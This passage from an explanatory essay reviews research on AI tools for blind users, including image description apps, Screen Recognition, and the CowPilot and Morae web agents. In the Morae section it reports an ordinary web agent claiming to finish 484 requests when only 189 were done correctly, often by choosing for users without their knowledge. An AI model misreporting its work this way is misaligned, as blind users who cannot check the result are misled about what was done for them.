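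This makes the study's success rate hard to interpret. In the largest group of diary conversations, those with a short follow-up from the user, 83% met the user's goal, but users mostly made that judgment themselves. A user who accepted a wrong setting would count that conversation as a success.

The replies were also long. In the diaries, users typically entered 10 words and got 160 back. Mirchandani (2026) made this the main point of *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users*, which reported the research in October. The app's design was partly responsible, because users couldn't send a question with their first photo and had to get a general description before asking one. In 2010, VizWiz had let users send a question with the photo. Length also makes errors harder to find, because a single wrong number can be surrounded by correct information.

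The participants mostly used Be My AI when little was at stake. About 93% of the diary interactions were for leisure, and in 85% the user wasn't in a hurry. They may have been choosing tasks by how much harm an error could do, as Bigham would want, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether the app's faults had influenced these choices. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants did use their app when more was at stake, for medicines and food allergies.

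### Comparing several answers

Some blind people already check a description by running the same photo through several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated this comparison. Their prototype had three models describe an image three times each, then combined the nine descriptions. It could include the disagreements in a single description, so that a chair became "red, pink, or magenta". It could also list separately what the models agreed and disagreed on.

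Fifteen blind and low-vision people compared the combined descriptions with a single description and with a plain list of several. They identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined descriptions as with a single one, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing variations. The method suits long descriptions because it shows which details are doubtful, which one confidence score for a whole paragraph can't do. It also works with commercial models that don't come with access to their internal probabilities.

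Comparing models catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but the descriptions can also agree and be wrong. If glare on a bottle makes a 6 look like an 8, all nine descriptions may give the wrong dose, and the user will be more confident in it than before. For a medicine label, a second photo from another angle or a call to a sighted person is a better check because it adds new evidence.

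Few people have such a tool. Major commercial visual aids still don't indicate how reliable each output is, according to the December report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), which covers a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*.

### Describing people

Confidence scores help when there is a right answer that the software might miss, but descriptions of people often don't have one. *It's Complicated* (2021), by Cynthia Bennett, Bigham and four co-authors, is about describing race, gender and disability in images. They interviewed screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees relied on descriptions of other people and had also had their own appearance described wrongly.

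The interviewees wanted descriptions to mention people's appearance when it mattered to the picture. Sighted people see at once whether everyone on a company's leadership page is white, but blind readers miss this if the description leaves it out. The interviewees also worried about describers guessing, and preferred the words that people use for themselves. If a describer didn't know those words, visible details such as skin tone, hair and clothes were safer than an identity label.

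AI describers usually work only from the picture. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI and an analysis of its descriptions, found that the tool misinterpreted social contexts and people's identities. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but a photo often doesn't show a person's gender or whether they are disabled, so even nine models that agree someone is a man could be wrong.

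Tang and colleagues' objection to training AI on sighted people's descriptions is strongest here. Gurari and colleagues meant the answers in the VizWiz dataset to represent "common sense from sighted people". That standard works for the colour of a shirt, but for a stranger's gender it would reward a model for repeating what most sighted workers assumed.

A correct description can still be a bad one. If it mentions race only for people who aren't white, it treats white people as the default. Mentioning a wheelchair may be useful in a photo of a building's new entrance but intrusive in a portrait of a lawyer. The person in the picture may also want something different from the person listening to the description. Staff pictured on a company's website can decide how they are described by writing the descriptions themselves, but a blind passenger who asks an app who is sitting opposite on a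 train gets only what the camera shows.

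## Software that reads and operates apps for blind users: Screen Recognition, CowPilot and Morae

An app can be as hard for a blind person to use as the smooth microwave panels that VizLens labelled. If a developer draws a "Pay" button but leaves out its accessibility metadata, a screen reader may say only "button" or skip the button.

In *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021), Bigham and 11 colleagues at Apple compared what people could see on 77,637 iPhone screens from 4,068 popular free apps with what the apps made available to VoiceOver, the iPhone's built-in screen reader. They estimated that 59% of the screens had at least one visible element that VoiceOver couldn't reach, and that 94% of the apps had at least one such screen. On 4% of the screens, VoiceOver had nothing to read. Some developers don't know about accessibility or don't make it a priority. Others build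 apps with tools that offer little support for it, and an old app may have nobody left to fix it.

### Working out the labels from the picture

Screen Recognition works from the image on the screen, not the app's code. For its training data, ten workers went through the apps taking screenshots, and forty others drew a box around each visible element and labeled it as one of 12 types, such as text, icon or slider. The researchers used 72,635 of the screens to train a model that finds and classifies these elements, and tested it on 5,002 screens from other apps.

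The model had to run on the phone. A more standard design took over a second per screen and more than 120 MB of memory, so the team chose a smaller one that needed about 10 milliseconds and 20 MB. Because the model runs on the phone, a screen showing a bank balance or a private message doesn't have to go to a company's server.

The model scored 71.3% for mean average precision, a measure that reflects both missed elements and false detections. A detection counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. This average gives rare types of element the same weight as common ones, and the score rises to 82.7% when common types count for more. The model did well on text (87.5%) but badly on ticked checkboxes (27.4%), which it often mistook for icons. Such a mistake could matter to someone who needs to know whether they have already agreed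 to share their data.

A list of boxes is still tedious to listen to. Over five months, three blind quality engineers and two accessibility engineers at Apple helped the team improve the results. Existing iPhone software read the text and named common icons. New rules grouped related elements, such as a picture and its caption, which cut the average number of items to swipe through from about 22 to 12. To order the elements, the software looked for horizontal gaps that divided the screen into bands, then for vertical gaps within each band, and repeated these steps until it could divide no further. On 280 of 380 test screens, the result exactly matched the order that accessibility experts at Apple had chosen.

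The team also had to decide when to call an icon a button. Users who don't hear "button" may still try tapping the icon, but users who hear it are confused if tapping does nothing. So the team set the threshold so that 90% of the icons announced as buttons really were buttons, although this meant missing about a quarter of the real ones. This is another example of Bigham's point that some errors are worse than others.

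Nine experienced VoiceOver users then tried Screen Recognition, mostly on apps they had chosen for being hard to use. They spent ten minutes on each app with ordinary VoiceOver and ten with Screen Recognition. Their average usability rating rose from 2.08 to 3.73 out of 5. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because participants knew which system the researchers had built and four of the nine worked for Apple. But one participant also got the high score in a game that had previously been completely unusable, which is hard to attribute to politeness.

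Some faults came from relying on an image of the screen. In a book app, Screen Recognition could read the text, but the participant couldn't turn the page because that took a swipe from the edge of the screen, which nothing visible indicated. An icon was labelled "down arrow", and the participant had to try it to discover that it moved an item down a list.

### Does automatic repair let developers off?

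Bigham later described where Screen Recognition fits in the iPhone as a whole, with Chris Fleizach, who led the development of VoiceOver for the iPhone. Fleizach and Bigham (2024), in *System-class Accessibility*, argue that access depends on support built into the operating system, and they name three components:

- other ways of putting information in and getting it out, such as touch gestures, speech and braille
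- programming interfaces through which apps describe their contents and controls
- accessibility services, such as VoiceOver, that connect the two

With VoiceOver on, a single touch reads out what is under the finger and a double tap activates it. VoiceOver has to get that information from the app and start speaking within 0.4 seconds. Apple's standard buttons and menus come with metadata, so a developer who uses them gets basic accessibility without extra work. Screen Recognition is the fallback when a developer builds something unusual and doesn't describe it.

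Accessibility practitioners such as Eric Eggert and Adrian Roselli object that automatic repair excuses developers from making their apps accessible. A company that expects the phone to generate labels for its app has less reason to pay someone to write them, which leaves blind users with labels that may be wrong.

Apple's researchers agreed that the guesses are worse. One participant rated a social media app 5 with ordinary VoiceOver and 4 with Screen Recognition, because the developers had set VoiceOver to read only the essential part of each post, while Screen Recognition read everything, including the counts of likes and reposts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that "the most accessible experiences are still created by app developers". They also hoped to build their model into developers' tools to flag missing labels before an app came out.

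This shows that the team didn't intend Screen Recognition to replace developers' work, but some developers may treat it that way. The study can't show whether they do, because it measured how well the feature worked for users, not what developers did afterwards. A better test would check whether developers improved their apps' own labels more slowly once the feature was available.

Even if they did, withholding the feature would be a poor remedy. Developers had decades of standards, training and testing tools before it existed, and most of the apps in Apple's sample still had gaps. Withholding it to keep up the pressure on developers would make apps harder for blind users to use, including old apps that no one will ever fix. Apple could press developers more directly by rejecting apps with unlabelled buttons when it reviews them for its store.

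Developers may now have another reason to write good labels. Fleizach and Bigham note that AI agents increasingly operate apps through the same accessibility services that screen readers use. A shop whose "Add to basket" button has no label may therefore lose both blind customers and customers who send an agent to shop for them.

### CowPilot: five seconds to object

A web agent is an AI system that clicks, types and makes choices in websites or apps for a user. Screen Recognition lets blind users hear what is on a screen, but they still have to go through it item by item, which an agent could do for them.

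Bigham helped supervise CowPilot, a browser extension in which a person and an agent share the work. The agent highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can also reject the step, or take over and then hand control back. The agent receives a record of what the user did so that it doesn't repeat those steps.

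In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested this on 27 tasks from a standard benchmark for web agents, with three of the researchers acting as the users. The agent ran on either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Average steps by the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 |
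| Person with Llama | 81% | 4.2 |

The clearest benefit is that the person does less work, taking about one step per task with GPT-4o instead of ten. The gain in success over a person working alone is small, at one or two tasks out of 27. With the weaker model, people did worse than they had without help.

The users mostly stepped in when the agent was stuck or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. They could see well enough to follow a highlight on the page, and they had built the system, so they knew what to watch for. A blind user would have to listen to the proposed step, and perhaps check the page around it, before the five seconds ran out. A user who didn't step in might still be listening to the screen reader rather than agreeing to the step.

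### Morae: the flavours nobody mentioned

Morae's agent is designed to detect when the user should make a decision. Bigham built Morae with Yi-Hao Peng, also at Carnegie Mellon, and researchers at Adobe and Berkeley. They began by giving four blind and low-vision people an ordinary web agent for a week. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Morae* that the participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out. The agent reported finishing 484 of them, but had done only 189 correctly.

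Of the other 295, 113 were plain failures. The remaining 182 went wrong because the user never got to make a necessary choice. In 107 of these, the request lacked a detail, such as the date of a flight, and in the other 75, several options fit equally well.

In an example the researchers based on one participant's request, a shopper asks an agent to "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" on the website of the American retailer Target. An ordinary agent searches, sorts by price and adds the first result. This follows the instruction, but three flavours share the lowest price and their ratings differ. A sighted shopper watching the screen would probably see these options, while a blind shopper hears only that the water is in the cart. The researchers interviewed participants about cases like this and found that in 95% of them the participant had never realised there was a choice.

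Morae uses GPT-4o to read a simplified version of the page's code along with a screenshot. At each step, the model generates questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it or whether the user has left out a detail, and then answers them. A single "yes" means that there is a choice to make. Morae then follows four rules:

- If an essential step is unfinished, such as sorting by price, do that first.
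- If there is a choice and Morae has enough information to explain it, pause and ask the user.
- If there is a choice but not enough information, look for more, such as flavours and ratings.
- If there is no choice, carry on.

For the sparkling water, Morae sorts the results, finds the tie, collects the differences and plays a tone. It then shows a short form listing the flavours, which the user can navigate with a screen reader.

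The researchers tested Morae's pausing on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. Morae paused at 69.8% of the points where it should have, compared with 59.1% for Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. GPT-4o, when simply instructed to pause if the user's preference was unclear, did so at 18.6%. But only 59.7% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and the rest were unnecessary or too early.

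Overall, Morae completed 55.2% of the tasks correctly and Operator 53.1%. Morae did better on tasks that needed a pause (65.6% to Operator's 50.8%) but worse on tasks that didn't (44.8% to 55.5%), so it benefited from a test in which half the tasks needed one. In the field study, the researchers identified a missed choice in just under a third of the feasible requests. At that proportion, the same success rates would put Operator slightly ahead, by about 54% to 51%.

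Newer models complete many more tasks than either of these agents did, but even an agent that is better at using websites has to ask someone which flavour they like, or remember it. Edwards and Schuster (2026) point out that human programmers ask questions when their instructions lack important context, while developers have mostly optimised AI agents to keep working on their own.

### What a pause costs

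Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the ordinary agent for tasks such as buying the highest-rated beer, changing a calendar event and adding page numbers to a document. All ten preferred Morae. They completed an average of 5.5 out of 9 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the ordinary agent.

They also made more varied choices. Peng and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if everyone ends up with the same option and rises as their choices spread out. It was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with the ordinary agent, which mostly gave people with different tastes the same option.

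Pausing was only one reason Morae did better. Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it, which a screen reader can't read, so participants had trouble checking what it had done. Morae worked in the user's own browser, played a sound for each action and gave a confirmation at the end. With those features, Operator might have closed some of the gap without asking any more questions.

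Morae was also slower, averaging 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the ordinary agent. Over nine tasks, using Morae would take about six minutes longer than using Operator, but would result in roughly one more choice that matched the user's preferences and one or two more completed tasks. That delay is easier to justify for avoiding a flight on the wrong day than for getting the right flavour of drink.

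As with checking a doubtful label, a pause is more worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. A user can easily replace a wrong flavour in the cart before paying, if they know there were others, but can't easily replace a non-refundable ticket. The value of a pause also depends on the person. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed but thought other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to hear how confident the agent was in the options it offered.

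Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, with a threshold that varies by user and task, so that an agent would stop more readily at a payment than while scrolling. This would help reduce needless questions. After dismissing several, a user may start accepting the first option without listening, which means the agent is again choosing for them.

An agent that stops and explains the options can still be a faster way to shop than a screen reader alone. In interviews after the field study, the four participants averaged 217 seconds per task with a screen reader alone and 42 with the ordinary agent. Morae's time in the later study was 129 seconds, though the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

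### Alignment, or human-computer interaction?

AI researchers call the work of making AI do what people want "alignment". Bigham was one of the advisers on a review of more than 400 alignment papers, and Peng also took part. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment should run in two directions. Developers should fit AI to people's values and let people steer it, and people also need help to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. In *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) use the review to argue that researchers should say explicitly what they mean by alignment.

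The review distinguishes an agent that follows a person's instructions from one that does what they would want if they were rational and informed. The ordinary agent met the first standard when it bought the cheapest sparkling water. It may not have met the second, because the shopper didn't know there were other flavours. Training a model on what most people prefer wouldn't solve this, since it might pick the most popular flavour for everyone.

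Morae also does some of what the review asks for in the other direction, "aligning humans to AI". A user can ask how to do a task without the agent, and Morae explains it with the shortcuts for their own screen reader, which makes them less dependent on the agent. Aligning humans to AI would be a worse idea if it meant expecting blind users to learn to work around an agent's faults, as many already do with badly built apps.

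Researchers in human-computer interaction had worked on such problems long before these were called alignment. Bigham co-wrote a 2009 paper on TrailBlazer, a system for guiding blind people through websites. In posts in 2026, he wrote about clarifying questions and about newcomers who say "human-AI alignment" when they mean human-computer interaction. Gilbert (2024) goes further in *HCC Is All You Need*, arguing that alignment, or at least "the sensible kind", is a type of human-centred computing. According to the blog post *who understands alignment anyway* (2024), many in the field had earlier bristled when the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline".

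They make a good case about shopping agents. When to interrupt a user and how to present the options are standard questions in interface design, and someone who treats them as new may repeat old mistakes. But alignment researchers also worry about AI systems that might seek power, or whose work is too complex for people to check, and a well-designed form won't solve those problems. Blind users already have trouble checking an AI's work, and participants in the Morae study had to take Operator's work on trust.
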